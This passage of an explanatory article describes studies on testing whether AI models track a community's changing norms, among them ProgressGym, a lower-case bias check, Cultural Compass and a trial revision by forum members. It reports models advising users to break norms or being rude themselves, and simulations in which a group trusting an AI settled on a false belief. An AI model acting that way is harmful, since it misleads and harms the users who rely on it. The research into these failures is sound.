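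Neither study ran the forum's version of the test, because the surveys ended by 2023, before most of these models' training data did. The models missed changes that their training data could have covered, so there is little reason to expect them to detect a change on the forum that appears in neither their training data nor their prompt.

### ProgressGym's nine centuries

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to test models on changing values without waiting for a community's values to change. They trained a small and a large version of the language model Llama 3 on each century's writing, using texts from 1221 to 2022. Each of the 18 resulting models stands in for the people of its century. When asked how God and the King are related, the large thirteenth-century model answers that God is the ultimate ruler and the King is accountable to him, while the large twenty-first-century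 model answers that it depends on the culture and religion.

To compare values, the researchers asked each model 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. They measured how similar two such lists were by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions. They set three tasks and added up the similarities over the centuries.

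| Task | What the AI model has to do | Best score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Match each century's values after learning that century's preferences | 7.03 | 8 |
| Predicting | Come close to the values of later centuries as well | 31.7 | 45 |
| Co-evolving | Learn from the stand-in for people while also influencing it, without holding back its progress | 39.0 | 45 |

The simplest method retrained the AI model on the current century's preferences. Another extended past trends and trained the model on the forecast, as someone who saw support for film boxes rise from 30% to 50% might prepare for 70%. The first method scored highest for following and predicting. Forecasting scored highest for co-evolving, but only by 39.0 to 38.6. Some methods damaged the model so badly that it stopped following instructions, and one of them scored 0.58 out of 8 for following.

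These results, which Qiu and colleagues call exploratory, don't establish that a model can follow changing values. A score of 7.03 means an average similarity of 0.88, but on many moral questions the stand-ins for different centuries were very similar to one another, so a model that never changed might also have scored well. The published results don't include such a model for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent. They also ran the tasks only with the small models, and Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any of the older writing.

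Later researchers have addressed that last problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes models that learn only from text written before a cut-off date, and suggests showing them "future" events to see how they react. Others have continued to study the co-evolving task. For *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with trust between people and the AI just above their threshold for lock-in, and the group settled on a false belief every time.

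### Changing one feature at a time

A model can match members' decisions for the wrong reasons. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgements and reasons from people and models on 500 moral cases. The models often agreed with the majority but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and what people deserve. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

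The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision, so the builder should also test the decision directly. She copies 50 settled posts into lower case and confirms that members would treat both versions the same. The model decides differently on seven of the pairs, and in six of those it deletes only the lower-case version. When she runs identical posts twice, it changes its decision on only one. It has evidently learned to penalise lower case, which members don't mind. Its 95% score didn't reveal this because only five of the 160 settled posts were in lower case.

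A model that never deletes anything would pass this test, so the builder also needs pairs that differ in something members do care about, such as whether a post about a new camera asks a question. For these pairs, the model's decision should change when the members' decision does.

Most of the models in *Reading the Room* tended to copy habits that nobody enforced (over-imitation), but GPT-5.6 Sol did not do this in a small test in *NormGym*. Both experiments used simulated groups, so neither shows how a moderation model would treat real posts.

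### Norms in open conversation

The forum's assistant answers questions, so its replies can't be scored as "keep" or "delete". *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, January 2026) presents a taxonomy for testing whether models respect norms in ordinary conversation, with six dimensions in three groups. The table applies it to a norm the forum might have, "Don't sneer at a beginner's equipment".

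| Group | Dimension | On the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual frame | Cultural context | Members of the photography forum |
| | Situational context | When a beginner asks for help |
| | Interactional context | Between people, and between a person and an AI |
| Norm specification | Domain of conduct | Language, as opposed to behaviour or belief |
| | Mode of articulation | An instruction, as opposed to a description of what people do |
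| Mechanism of enforcement | Basis of adherence | Informal pressure, as opposed to law |

The interactional context matters most for a test, because an assistant can break a norm through its advice or its own behavior. It might advise a member to post a picture of her unopened film, which would get her into trouble with other members, or it might be rude to her itself. Some norms may apply to only one kind of interaction. For example, members who dislike chatbot captions don't object to captions written by people.

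Cheng and colleagues created 40 prompts for each norm by combining four kinds of request, five scenarios and two versions, one that named the country and one that didn't. Some prompts were controls unrelated to the norm. One language model picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the reply broke them. When the prompt didn't name the country, Gemini 2 Flash encouraged users to break a norm between people 22% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4%. The models themselves broke a norm 23%, 11% and 5% of the time, respectively. Naming the country reduced Gemini's rate of bad advice to 16% but raised Claude's to 7%. All three models broke fewer norms from Western countries such as Sweden than from China or South Korea.

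The researchers ran the test only once, in May and June 2025, and no human experts checked the judges' decisions, so small differences between models may mean nothing. The method also starts from a list of written norms, so it can't detect that an assistant has broken an unwritten one until a member notices and adds the norm to the list.

### A trial revision

The last test checks whether members can correct the mistakes found in the other tests. Suppose the 20 reversed posts all tell people where to buy film. The builder asks two members who can't code to make the model accept such posts without her help, using only the forum's normal procedure. Their new rule corrects 18 of the 20 but introduces mistakes on three other settled posts, so the settled score rises from 132 to 147 out of 160, or about 92%. They then restore the old version, and the model should return to its earlier decisions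 on all 200 posts, apart from the occasional decision that varies between runs of the same version.

The model fails if members need the builder's help, if its decisions don't change, if too many unrelated decisions change, or if restoring the old version doesn't bring back the old decisions. A model with a settled score of 95% can fail in any of these ways. It would then match the forum's present standard well, but members couldn't correct it when the standard changed.

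Botender has come closest to passing this test. Members of Discord servers changed their own bots, though those bots couldn't delete posts. The Collective Intelligence Project hasn't reported running such a test on its three community models. None of these studies ran all five tests on one system, so they can't show whether members can also correct a model that agrees with them today.
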